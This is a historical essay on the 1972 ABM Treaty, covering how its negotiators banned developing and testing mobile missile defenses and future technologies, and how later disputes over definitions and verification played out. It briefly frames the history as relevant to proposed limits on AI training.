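# The ABM Treaty's limits on developing and testing missile defenses, and what they suggest for limits on AI training

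## Why the superpowers limited missile defense in 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It entered into force on 3 October 1972 and ended on 13 June 2002, six months after the United States gave notice of its withdrawal. While the treaty was in force, neither country could lawfully build a missile defense of its whole territory. The two governments also agreed not to develop or test certain kinds of defense. The ban on development and testing is relevant to proposals to limit AI research and training, which also aim to stop a technology before anyone uses it.

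### Missiles and interceptors

A strategic ballistic missile is a rocket that carries nuclear warheads from one superpower's territory, or from a submarine, to targets in the other's homeland. The rocket burns only at the start of the flight, and the warheads coast the rest of the way. Land-based ones are called intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs, and their flight lasts about half an hour.

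That flight has four phases. In the boost phase, which takes three to five minutes, the main rocket lifts its load into space. In the post-boost phase, a smaller rocket points each warhead toward its target and may release decoys. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for about twenty minutes. Finally, they reenter the atmosphere at about seven kilometers per second and reach the ground in under a minute.

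The defenses of 1972 could act only in the last two phases. They consisted of radars to find and track the warheads, interceptor missiles to destroy them, and launchers. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in December 1966, describes how the American parts would work. A long-range radar would detect the incoming objects early enough for computers to work out their paths. A second radar would guide Spartan, a large interceptor with a range of more than 400 nautical miles (about 740 kilometers), which would kill warheads above the atmosphere with X-rays from its own nuclear explosion. Sprint, a short-range nuclear interceptor that climbed to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, would attack whatever got past Spartan. Its speed let the defender wait until the air had slowed the light decoys and separated them from the heavy warheads. These parts went into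 Safeguard, the system Nixon announced in 1969, mainly to protect ICBM silos.

The Soviet system around Moscow was cruder. Its interceptor, which Western analysts named Galosh, was large and slow, its local radars turned mechanically, and McNamara had no evidence of a Soviet equivalent to Sprint. He expected the system to have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971, but the Soviets then cut their plans back. A CIA paper of August 1970, cited in Burr's (2001) collection of declassified records, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, offered a probable reason: Soviet planners had recognized that a determined attacker could beat the system by sending more objects at once than the radars could handle (saturation) or more than the interceptors could hit (exhaustion).

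A missile defense can run out of interceptors sooner if it fires several at each target. A US Army plan of 1959 called for three interceptors against each attacking ICBM, because any single shot may miss. If each shot succeeds 70 percent of the time and the misses are independent, one shot per warhead lets 30 percent through, while three let through 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. But a site with 100 interceptors that fires three at every object can engage only 33 objects.

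- If each missile carries one warhead, 33 missiles use up the site.
- If each carries three warheads, as the American Minuteman III did, 11 missiles use it up.
- If each also releases six decoys that the radar cannot tell from warheads, every missile calls for 27 interceptors, and the fourth missile overwhelms the site.

According to the Department of State's (1972) letter sending the treaty to Nixon, in May 1972 the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,618, finished or under construction. The argument about decoys understates Sprint's effectiveness, because Sprint could ignore the simpler decoys. However, the misses would not really be independent, because a nuclear burst high in the atmosphere, even one from the defender's own interceptor, can blind radars over a wide area. McNamara admitted that nobody knew how many such bursts the Soviets would need.

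### Deterrence and the argument over defense

Neither government could stop a large attack, so each relied on the threat of retaliation to deter one. McNamara (1967), in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, gave the standard definitions. An assured-destruction capability is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. A first-strike capability is the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. Deterrence is mutual when both countries have an assured-destruction capability and neither has a first-strike capability. McNamara said the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert, and estimated that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

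A missile defense upsets this arrangement even if it could never stop a full attack, because it might stop the missiles a country had left after most were destroyed on the ground. The threatened country can restore its position by adding warheads. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" and gave it as the main reason for not building a heavy American defense.

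His memorandum from the previous year had quantified this argument by estimating American deaths from a Soviet first strike in 1976 under two versions of the proposed defense. For each version, it gave one estimate assuming no Soviet reaction and another assuming the Soviets added mobile ICBMs.

| US program | Investment | US deaths, no Soviet reaction | Soviet reaction | US deaths after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
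| No new defense | – | 100 million | – | 100 million |
| Lighter defense, 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 200 missiles | 90 million |
| Heavier defense, 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 650 missiles | 75 million |

These estimates favored the defense, since they assumed that it would work well. McNamara's claim about cost was weaker, because it depended on how many American deaths the Soviets thought they had to threaten in order to deter. They could offset $4 of American spending with $1 if they thought 22 million was enough, but they would have to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar if they thought they needed 66 million. His case therefore rested less on offense being cheap than on the Soviets being determined to pay for it. McNamara called that determination a virtual certainty, and his best evidence was the American response to the first Soviet defenses. The United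 States was preparing missiles with multiple warheads and had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on decoys and other penetration aids.

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, found this way of thinking repellent. The Department of State's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) records his talks in London that February. Kosygin granted that defenses were costly and stimulated the buildup of offensive weapons. But he asked what sort of philosophy was concerned with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", and he predicted that any money saved on defense would go into offensive weapons. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* describes him as "still shocked" when he met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June. His prediction held up fairly well. The agreement on offensive arms that accompanied the ABM Treaty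 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to multiply their warheads.

Others thought it unwise to give up defenses. A limited system might at least work against a small attacker. McNamara estimated that one costing about $4 billion could keep American deaths from 75 Chinese missiles below two million, and in September 1967 he announced a light deployment on those grounds. Burr recounts that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon in May 1969 that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest" because it would help the Soviets retaliate against an American first strike. Kissinger doubted that a president facing heavier retaliation would stand as firm in a crisis.

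Three years later Kissinger was defending the treaty before Congress with McNamara's argument. By then the United States had little missile defense to give up. Safeguard had survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie, and Congress kept resisting funding for more sites. In January 1971 Kissinger's staff passed on an estimate that, against the worst threat forecast for 1979, only about ten more Minuteman missiles would survive with four Safeguard sites than with no defense. The Soviets had meanwhile come to favor limits on defense, and the two countries had been negotiating since November 1969. Nixon and Kissinger could get limits on Soviet arms by trading away a weak system that Congress might not fund.

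The Senate approved the treaty on 3 August 1972 by 88 votes to 2. The two dissenters were James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama, according to Lang (2017) in *SMDC History*, an Army account. They held the treaty "immoral" because the country was giving up "an available means of defending its population". Their argument depended heavily on such a means being available, but by McNamara's figures a defense would save most of the people at risk only if the Soviets did not respond while the Americans built it.

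### The terms of the treaty

The treaty's full text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), defines an ABM system in Article II as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles or their parts in flight. In Article I, each side agreed not to deploy ABM systems to defend its national territory and not to provide "a base" for such a defense. As an example of such a base, the Department of State cited a radar network that could later support a nationwide system.

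Article III allowed each country to deploy missile defenses at only two sites, one around the capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each site could have a radius of 150 kilometers and hold no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. Radars around the capital had to fit into six small complexes, while the silo field could have two large radars and eighteen smaller ones. The two sides also agreed to keep the centers of each country's sites at least 1,300 kilometers apart, so that neither side could merge its sites into a regional defense.

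The treaty allowed the two types of site that the countries were already building. The Soviets were defending Moscow, and the Americans were defending silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The United States had to give up a second silo site it had begun in Montana. Neither government much wanted its other permitted site, and in a Protocol of 3 July 1974 they cut the allowance to one each. Each country could switch once to the other type of site, by giving notice in a year when the treaty was due for its five-year review, but neither did. The United States finished Grand Forks in 1975 and shut it down in 1976, while the Soviets kept their site at Moscow.

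Under Article XII, each government checked the other's compliance using its own "national technical means", meaning reconnaissance satellites and other remote sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. There were no inspectors, and neither country had to change its existing construction practices to make monitoring easier.

When a satellite picture raised a doubt, a government could take it to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body established by Article XIII. The Commission considered questions of compliance and ambiguous situations, and either side could volunteer information to clear them up. It also discussed amendments and changes in the strategic situation. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, the Commission could not impose sanctions on a violator, so any remedy for a serious breach was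 up to the injured government.

The treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its supreme interests. The withdrawing side had to state what those events were. On 9 May 1972, before the signing, the American delegation declared that failure to agree on fuller limits for offensive arms within five years could be grounds for withdrawal.

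### Breakout, and why deployment limits were not enough

Articles I and III limit deployment, meaning weapons in place for use. With limits only at that stage, a rival would catch cheating late. A country could develop a new defense, test it until it worked and open the production lines while keeping no more than its permitted 100 interceptors in the field. It could then leave the treaty, or simply violate it, and put up a nationwide defense before its rival had built the missiles to get through, which is known as breakout. The required six months' notice of withdrawal is poor protection against this because a new missile force takes years to build.

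The danger was modest with the fixed systems of 1972 because they were slow to deploy. According to McNamara's memorandum, if Johnson had ordered deployment in January 1967, with most of the components already in development, the first sites would have entered service in fiscal year 1971 and the lighter defense would have been complete in fiscal year 1974. Most of that work, especially on the big radars, would have been visible to satellites. The negotiators could therefore leave the development and testing of fixed, land-based systems largely unrestricted. Article IV exempted such work from the deployment limits if it took place at agreed test ranges, with no more than fifteen launchers there in total. The American ranges were White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet one was near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan.

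Mobile defenses, meaning those based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, would give much less warning than fixed ones. Mobile interceptors and radars need little site preparation, so a country could produce them in quantity and then field them quickly. Weapons in orbit would cover the whole country from the start. The two governments therefore set the limit at an earlier stage for mobile defenses, promising in Article V not to develop or test them, as well as not to deploy them.

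Tests are also often visible to outsiders. McNamara thought that if the Soviets built multiple warheads for their largest missile, American intelligence would probably detect the testing about two years before the weapon was ready. If a treaty bans testing as well as deployment, the other government can object when it detects the test and still have about two years to prepare a response.

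## How the ban on developing and testing mobile defenses was written, 1971–1972

The ban on developing and testing mobile defenses began as an American proposal. On 12 August 1971, Nixon sent new instructions to the American delegation at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). *NSDM List 2*, an index of such directives, lists them as National Security Decision Memorandum 127 (NSDM 127). According to Burr's summary, Nixon wanted the Soviets to agree that neither country would deploy an ABM system that used devices other than interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and that neither would develop, test, produce or deploy a mobile ABM system.

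This arrangement protected secret American work on lasers that might one day destroy warheads from fixed mounts on land. Because Nixon asked only for a ban on deploying such weapons, American scientists could keep developing and testing them. He also told the delegation to avoid "detailed discussion" of future systems, so as not to draw attention to American interest in them. But he wanted both governments to understand that neither could use future systems or components to get around the agreement.

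### A month of argument in Washington

Only three weeks earlier, the White House had decided the opposite. On 20 July, in the National Security Council's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)* (1971), Kissinger told the delegation to leave both countries free to deploy future systems that did not use interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. He called the decision tentative, pending a study by the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials that he chaired.

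State Department officials disagreed about whether the agreement should block new missile defense technologies. J. Graham Parsons, the department's representative on the delegation, admitted that laser weapons sounded like "Buck Rogers", but he sympathized with the Pentagon's representatives, who thought it imprudent to block new technologies through an agreement with the Soviets. Seymour Weiss, an official in Washington, doubted that the threat of retaliation would deter a "madman" and did not want to give up a possible defense. Gerard Smith, the head of the delegation, instead wanted the agreement to cover "all conceivable systems for countering ballistic missiles".

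In a message to the president on 7 August, *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, Smith (1971) argued that limiting only missiles and radars would produce "just a temporary truce in ABMs", followed by a race to build futuristic ones. It would also undermine the limits the Americans were already seeking. One proposal in Washington would have allowed lasers to replace radars but not interceptors. The Soviets could then have built a nationwide network of laser sensors while the Americans insisted on tight controls on radars. Smith also saw little point in stopping the Soviets from turning anti-aircraft missiles into missile defenses if they could openly deploy a new kind of missile defense across the country.

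Ronald Spiers, who directed the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, had proposed a compromise two days before. He recommended a complete ban on mobile systems, "current or future", from development onward. For fixed land-based systems, he advised against any limit on research and development of new concepts, to avoid "technical and operational surprise". If lasers turned out to work, the United States would already have a program of its own.

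The Verification Panel discussed the question on 9 August. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed restrictions on future systems. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Smith also headed, supported them, as did David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense. Kissinger wanted to postpone the matter because future systems would not be an "operational problem" until the 1980s. Burr thinks Packard's support may have been decisive. He also suggests that Nixon, who had forbidden Smith to propose a total ban on ABM systems, may have felt he could give way on this point.

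### Agreement on mobile defenses

The Americans presented their new language on 17 August. It extended the ban on mobile defenses beyond interceptors, launchers and radars to "other devices" that could perform the same functions. This meant asking the Soviets to give up weapons that the Americans were not free to describe.

*The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) recounts the awkward conversations that followed. Victor Karpov, a Soviet negotiator, said that if the Americans believed such systems existed, they should name them. Aleksander Shchukin, a scientist on the Soviet delegation, doubted that politicians and diplomats would care about future possibilities unless someone could point to a system in or near development. The Soviets also worried that such broad wording could cover their air defense missiles and radars. Sidney Graybeal, an American negotiator, later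 called his position a "Catch 22" because he had orders to get future systems covered but expected to "catch hell" if he described any.

The two sides settled the rule for mobile defenses within about a month. Graybeal recalled that Karpov at first seemed to have no instructions, and that they agreed quickly once Moscow had sent some. The negotiators replaced the list of hardware with a general phrase, "ABM systems or components". On 15 September, Karpov suggested deleting the list because the new wording made it unnecessary, and he accepted that the text referred to any present or future component.

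By 24 September, the mobile ban was in a joint draft, and it became the first paragraph of Article V. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) commits each side "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" that are "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based". Nixon's directive had also listed production, but the negotiators left that out. The omission probably mattered little, since a country would rarely mass-produce a weapon it had not tested, and satellites could not have seen what a factory was making.

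Karpov's remark matters because the final text of Article V no longer included the words "other devices." Someone reading only that text might think "components" meant just the interceptors, launchers and radars of 1972, which is how the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, read it in 1985. Senator Sam Nunn, who studied the classified record, found that negotiators on both sides had used "devices" and "components" interchangeably.

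Historians know what Karpov said mainly from American notes. De Tar relied on the reports of Nunn and Sofaer, who drew opposite conclusions from the same papers. Burr's collection also consists of American documents, some of them prepared by Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, who later wrote a book attacking Sofaer's interpretation. Two Soviet negotiators secretly recorded at least some later meetings with the Americans so that the Soviet military could be sure they had given away no secrets, but none of those recordings is in Burr's collection. The American notes are still good evidence because they date from long before anyone disputed the ban, but they cannot establish what officials in Moscow thought they were accepting.

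### "Currently consisting of"

The ban on mobile ABM systems could cover only what the treaty defined as an ABM system. Smith raised this with his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, on 17 September. Without a definition, he said, the Americans might think they had limited ABM systems and then discover "that in fact we had only limited launchers, interceptors, and radars".

A smaller group worked on the definition in Vienna that December. Garthoff, usually accompanied by Parsons, met with Oleg Grinevsky of the Soviet Foreign Ministry and Nikolai Kishilov from military intelligence. On 9 December, Grinevsky complained that the American definition was "troublesome" and unnecessary. He offered to accept it if the Americans dropped a separate paragraph on future systems, then numbered V(3). Garthoff refused because he wanted both the definition and the paragraph.

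On 20 December, Grinevsky pointed out that nothing in the draft connected the description of an ABM system with the list of its parts. He suggested adding "namely" or "consisting of". Either would have made the list look complete. A laser that shot down warheads would arguably not have been an ABM system, because it was not an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar. Garthoff proposed "currently consisting of" instead. He noted at the time that the purpose of an ABM system would stay the same, but its components could change. Grinevsky agreed to take the phrase to his delegation, and the Soviets accepted it.

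Article II therefore defines an ABM system by what it is for, which is stopping strategic ballistic missiles "or their elements in flight trajectory". The definition continues with "currently consisting of" and a list of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Garthoff understood the list as only a description of the hardware of 1972.

The Soviets accepted the phrase only after Garthoff assured them that the two sides would settle any limits on future systems elsewhere in the agreement. Sofaer later took this condition as a sign that the Soviets had not agreed to cover future systems. But a definition does not limit anything by itself, and Karpov had said in September that Article II imposed no obligations on future systems but that the parties might add one in Article V. In 1976, during the next round of arms talks, he said that the negotiators had inserted "currently" so that the treaty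 would cover future systems as well as existing ones. He said this nine years before the US government gave the Soviets any reason to defend that reading.

### Future systems at fixed sites

Paragraph V(3), which Grinevsky wanted to remove, would have forbidden either country to deploy future kinds of defense, even at fixed sites on land. The Soviets resisted this provision much longer than the mobile ban. At a meeting on 30 November, Shchukin accepted a ban on developing and deploying mobile systems but objected to an article on future systems. He said that "prohibiting something unknown" would create uncertainty about what the treaty covered, and that no serious treaty had ever done it.

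Shchukin gave a more practical reason on 10 December. New technology might produce components that did the same job as the existing ones, but better or more cheaply, and he asked, "why should those be prohibited?" He had just said that the agreement would prevent future systems from defending a whole country, so he was not asking for a way around the limits on deployment. The Soviets intended to keep their defense of Moscow and had an obvious interest in being able to improve it. Paul Nitze, an American delegate, suggested a compromise in which the two governments would agree in principle that neither would deploy a new type of ABM system until both had consented.

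Garthoff turned this into a draft on 21 December. Under the draft, neither side would use future components to circumvent the agreement. If either side developed such components, it would not deploy them "without prior consultations and agreement" in the Standing Consultative Commission. The Americans would withdraw V(3) in exchange for a clear understanding of this kind.

The Soviets were divided over how much to concede. On 11 January 1972, Grinevsky and Kishilov agreed with Garthoff that Articles I, II and III would ban future systems, and that the agreement should cover new kinds of components, such as laser interceptors. But Grinevsky hinted that other members of his delegation, presumably the military ones, would not yield. The two sides were still arguing over whether a country with a new system would need the other's agreement or only have to consult it.

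On 26 January, Grinevsky reported that the Soviets had "accepted the American position on the subject entirely", except that they wanted a jointly agreed interpretation rather than a treaty paragraph. On 1 February, he telephoned Garthoff to say that his delegation would probably accept the latest American text if it included the phrase "based on other physical principles". That wording suited a government that wanted to modernize, because a faster interceptor or a better radar would not count as a new physical principle. Article VII separately allowed each side to modernize and replace its permitted systems.

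The result was Agreed Statement D, which the heads of the two delegations initialed on 26 May 1972, the day of the signing. Its stated purpose, as printed in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), is "to insure fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy ABM systems" except as Article III permits. If "ABM systems based on other physical principles", with components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars, are "created in the future", then "specific limitations on such systems and their components would be subject to discussion" in the Standing Consultative Commission and to agreement under Article XIV, which covers amendments.

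The American delegation thought this left the ban on deployment intact. Article III forbade every ABM system except the ones it described, and it described only interceptors, launchers and radars. A country that wanted to install a laser defense at its permitted site would therefore have needed an amendment, which the other country could refuse. Amendments had to follow the same procedures as the treaty, so an American president would also have needed the Senate's approval.

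Garthoff's December draft said outright that neither side would deploy a new system without agreement, whereas Agreed Statement D refers to agreeing on "specific limitations" and relies on Article III for the prohibition. Statement D also doesn't mention mobile systems, because the Americans saw no need to mention what Article V already banned. As a result, the only sentence in the package expressly about future technologies covered only deployment. De Tar, following Nunn, attributes part of this vagueness to Nixon's willingness to accept a less explicit provision in order to keep American military research secret.

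### Components and adjuncts

The Soviets also wanted to use new technology to assist their existing defenses. On 31 January 1972, Garthoff told them this would be acceptable as long as the new devices were "adjuncts" and did not "substitute for" interceptors, launchers or radars.

An optical telescope at a missile defense site is an adjunct, which the treaty does not limit, if it helps the crew check what their radar has found and the radar still guides the interceptor. It becomes a component if it tracks the warhead and guides the interceptor so well that the site no longer needs its radar. The site could then use it only if both governments agreed. Article V would prohibit even developing and testing such a telescope on an aircraft.

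This distinction addressed the danger that Smith had described in August, when officials were considering whether to let lasers take over the work of radars. But it depends on what a device can do, which outsiders may find hard to judge. A sensor can begin as an aid and improve until it could replace the radar beside it, with little change in its appearance. Neither the treaty nor the agreed statements contains the word "adjunct". They use only the phrase "capable of substituting for" and give no test of how capable a device must be.

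### What each side could research, develop, test and deploy

John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser, wrote a series of article-by-article commentaries during the last months of the talks. Sofaer later cited the January and February 1972 versions, where brackets and a footnote suggested that the two sides had not yet agreed whether Article V covered new kinds of device. In the final version, dated 24 May, Rhinelander defined an ABM system to include future systems based on other physical principles.

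| Basing and technology | Research | Development | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, 1972 technology | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Allowed at the permitted sites, within the numerical limits |
| Fixed on land, future technology | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Banned unless both sides agreed to amend the treaty |
| Mobile, 1972 technology | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned |
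| Mobile, future technology | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The treaty did not define "develop", and the Americans interpreted the ban on development as starting at field testing. The ban on mobile defenses also applied at test ranges, because Article IV exempted work there only from the deployment limits in Article III. A country that tested a truck-mounted interceptor at an agreed range would still have violated Article V.

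The treaty also banned developing and testing some features of fixed systems. Article V covered launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time and equipment for reloading launchers rapidly. Agreed Statement E added interceptors that carried more than one independently guided warhead. Any of these would have let a country get more shots from the 100 launchers or 100 interceptors it was allowed at a site.

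The negotiators banned developing and testing mobile defenses, as well as deploying them, partly because a country could field them with little warning. A test of a mobile defense could also only be preparation for breaking or leaving the treaty, which allowed no mobile defenses at all. A test of a fixed interceptor, by contrast, might be preparation for deploying or modernizing a fixed defense, which each country could lawfully do. This made violations of the mobile ban easier to recognize, provided that the two sides agreed on what "mobile" meant. The Americans had said in May 1971 that the ban should rule out any launcher or radar that was not of a permanent fixed type. They raised the matter again in January 1972, asking whether the Soviets shared this view, and on 13 April the Soviets replied that there was "a general common understanding" on it.

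The ban on mobile lasers also required little sacrifice, because both sides thought such weapons were far off. Shchukin had called future systems "something unknown", and Kissinger did not expect to deal with them for about a decade. When the Senate considered the treaty in 1972, John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, testified that the United States had no program to develop a space-based system. Its work on future defenses involved fixed, land-based systems, which the treaty allowed it to develop and test.

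## Where research ended and banned development began, 1972–1985

Article V banned developing mobile missile defenses but did not define "develop", which engineers use for everything from early calculations to a weapon ready for production. In 1972 senators asked where in that process the ban began. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, answered that it began with field testing. Scientists could design a space-based laser, build a version and run it in a laboratory, but they could not field-test a prototype or even a "breadboard" model, a rough assembly of parts that works but lacks the form of a finished product.

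### The laboratory door

Smith gave this definition in a written answer printed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearings. *The ABM Treaty and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a lecture by the Harvard law professor Abram Chayes, quotes the main passage. The ban covered work on a component after it had left the laboratory for "the field testing stage, wherever performed".

Smith also explained that the treaty did not ban laboratory testing and other early work because they "would pose problems for verification by national technical means". A satellite can photograph a launch pad but not the inside of a building, and the treaty provided for no inspectors. If the treaty had banned laboratory work on mobile defenses, a government that obeyed would have closed its programs without knowing whether its rival had done the same. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic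 Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* gives the same explanation. According to Chayes, the Americans in particular insisted on having no obligations they could not verify.

Field tests are much harder to hide. A full test of an interceptor needs a rocket launch, a target missile and working radars, and the rockets usually radio back data that the other side can try to pick up. Chayes therefore suggested, as a rule of thumb, that an activity was "at least to a first approximation" testing or development if reconnaissance satellites could observe it, and research if they could not.

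The line between research and banned development was only approximate. A satellite might record a test without showing whether the device was a component, which the treaty limited, or an adjunct, which it did not. Whether a device had left the laboratory was also a poor measure of how close it was to working. A laser powerful enough to destroy a missile was still research if it stayed indoors, while a feeble early model of the same weapon could raise a treaty question if it was mounted on an aircraft for a trial. A country could therefore lawfully get a long way toward a banned weapon, but it could not lawfully find out whether the weapon worked under realistic conditions. Such testing was a large part of developing a device that had to hit a warhead from a moving platform.

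### How far the Soviets accepted the definition

Smith told the Senate that "both sides" understood development in this way, but the evidence that the Soviets did is fairly thin. The Soviets did not sign his answer to the senators, and the statements the two delegations initialed or exchanged in 1972 include an understanding about the word "mobile" but none about "develop". The Soviet negotiators seem to have accepted the American meaning implicitly, and the Americans did not ask them for a formal interpretation.

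The Russian version of the treaty, *Dogovor mezhdu SSSR i SShA ob ogranichenii sistem protivoraketnoi oborony* (1972), has the same legal force as the English one. Its Article V uses the verb *sozdavat'*, "to create", where the English has "develop". Article IV uses the more usual Russian word for development, *razrabotka*, for the work each side could do at its test ranges. The Russian Article II also uses a form of *sozdavat'* where the English refers to interceptors "constructed" for a missile defense.

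"Create" suggests bringing an actual device into existence, which fits the American view that research was unrestricted. But the Russian verb doesn't specify that the ban begins when work leaves the laboratory. It could be read as stricter than Smith's ban, if finishing a prototype in the laboratory counts as creating it, or as looser, if nothing has been created until engineers have a complete component.

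Soviet officials' public statements left the question open. When the Soviet legislature considered the treaty in 1972, the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, said that it placed no limits on "research and experimental work" on defending the country against missiles. Experimental work could include outdoor tests, but the treaty allowed field tests of fixed land-based defenses, the kind the Soviets had at the time, so Grechko was not necessarily contradicting Smith. Soviet conduct is better evidence. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, later testified that the Soviets had kept to the ban on developing and testing mobile defenses, whatever technology they used. That suggests they accepted a limit on field tests, though it doesn't show what they thought about laboratory work.

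The US government kept to Smith's definition for more than a decade. In its arms control impact statement for fiscal year 1984, which Chayes also quotes, the Reagan administration told Congress that the treaty would constrain work on space-based lasers and particle beams once the programs "enter the field testing phase".

Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's missile defense program, wanted development to be defined as starting later. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* said it starts when someone tests a system or component against a strategic missile in flight. On that reading, a country could have put interceptors in orbit and test-fired them for years without it counting as development, as long as it didn't fire them at a strategic missile. This is hard to reconcile with Smith's answer,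 which refers to field testing but not to a target. But the Heritage argument does point to a real oddity, which is that a ban on development adds little to a ban on testing if development begins with field testing. It mainly covers the work around the test, such as setting up a prototype in the field before switching it on.

### Test ranges

The treaty allowed each country to test fixed, land-based defenses outside the laboratory, but only at agreed test ranges. It also limited each country to fifteen launchers across all its ranges, so that neither could build an extra defensive site and call it a range. Fifteen launchers were enough for a test program but would have added little to the 100 allowed at a permitted site.

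The two delegations were less careful about where the ranges were. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* records that on 26 April 1972 the Americans named their own two ranges and the Soviet one near Sary Shagan, and said that any others would need prior agreement. The Soviets replied on 5 May that there was a common understanding on what test ranges were and that each side could identify the existing ones by national means, but they did not confirm the American list.

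In 1975, the Soviets took apart a new ABM radar, which Western analysts called Flat Twin, at the Sary Shagan test range and moved it to the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific. When the Americans objected, the Soviets said that Kamchatka was a test range too, although they had not identified it as one before. The two governments then worked out a new agreement on how to designate test ranges.

The move also raised the question of whether the Soviets were testing a mobile radar, which Article V banned even at a test range. Earlier ABM radars had taken years to build, and this one had been moved in months. During the talks, the Americans had described mobile systems as ones designed to move frequently during their service life, and they reportedly had in mind moves that took a week or less. By that standard Flat Twin was not mobile. A 1978 American government report estimated that one operational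 site using the new equipment would take about half a year to build, and a nationwide system would take years. The Reagan administration nevertheless called the radar's development a "potential violation". Neither the treaty nor the understanding on mobility specified how quickly a radar had to be movable to count as mobile, so both governments could claim to be applying the agreed text.

### Air defenses "tested in an ABM mode"

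The Americans worried more about the Soviet air defenses. The Soviet Union had a large network of missiles and radars for shooting down bombers, which the treaty did not limit. If the Soviets could upgrade this network to stop warheads too, they would have nationwide protection against missiles without deploying anything they called a missile defense.

In Article VI, each side promised not to give missiles, launchers and radars built for other purposes "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The first promise is hard to check, since an outsider can only estimate what a radar could do in a war. The second was meant to be easier to check, because a radar that has never tracked a warhead in a test is unlikely to do it reliably in battle.

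But the treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode" either, and the Russian phrase, *ispytan v tselyakh PRO*, means something closer to "tested for ABM purposes". The English wording points to how a country conducts a test, which sensors can partly record, while the Russian points to the test's purpose, which sensors cannot record.

On 7 April 1972, the Americans set out when they would consider equipment to have been tested in an ABM mode:

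- A launcher counts if someone uses it to launch an ABM interceptor.
- A missile counts if it flies against a target on a path like that of a strategic missile, or flies as part of a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same range. It also counts if it flies too high for the aircraft that air defenses are meant to stop.
- A radar counts if it takes measurements of such a target during reentry, or takes measurements in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same range.

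The Americans exempted radars used "for purposes such as range safety or instrumentation". Range safety means keeping the path of a test clear, and instrumentation means recording what happens in it. The Soviets never adopted these criteria, so they were evidence only of how the United States read Article VI.

Suppose the Soviets fire an ICBM with a dummy warhead toward Sary Shagan. An ABM radar there tracks the warhead as it reenters and guides an interceptor toward it, while an air-defense radar nearby tracks the same warhead. Under the American criteria, the air-defense radar has been tested in an ABM mode on two separate grounds, because it measured a reentering target and because it did so during an interceptor test. The Soviets could say they were only using it to record the test. The radar sends out the same signals either way, so the two uses look much the same from outside. Its crew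 also gets the same practice and the same data on how well it follows a warhead.

### The SA-5 dispute

American intelligence found that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, had operated during ABM tests at Sary Shagan in 1973 and 1974. Analysts could not rule out that the radar was used for range safety or instrumentation. The Americans raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, and the radar activity stopped soon afterward.

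The United States had neither proof nor a Soviet admission. The military stakes were probably modest. The SA-5 radar steered its beam mechanically, so it was poorly suited to handling many fast warheads, and according to the 1978 American report, a missile defense role would require "much more testing, and testing significantly different in form". The larger concern was that the Soviets might do the same with a better radar, so the two governments used the Commission to write the definition the treaty lacked.

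The United States and the Soviet Union initialed an Agreed Statement on 1 November 1978 and kept its text secret, although American officials later described parts of it. Under the statement, a radar counted as tested in an ABM mode if it tracked and guided an ABM interceptor, or if it tracked a strategic missile or warhead in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor. Tracking alone did not count. The two sides also agreed not to test air-defense and ABM components at the same time at the same test range, and not to use air-defense radars to measure strategic missiles.

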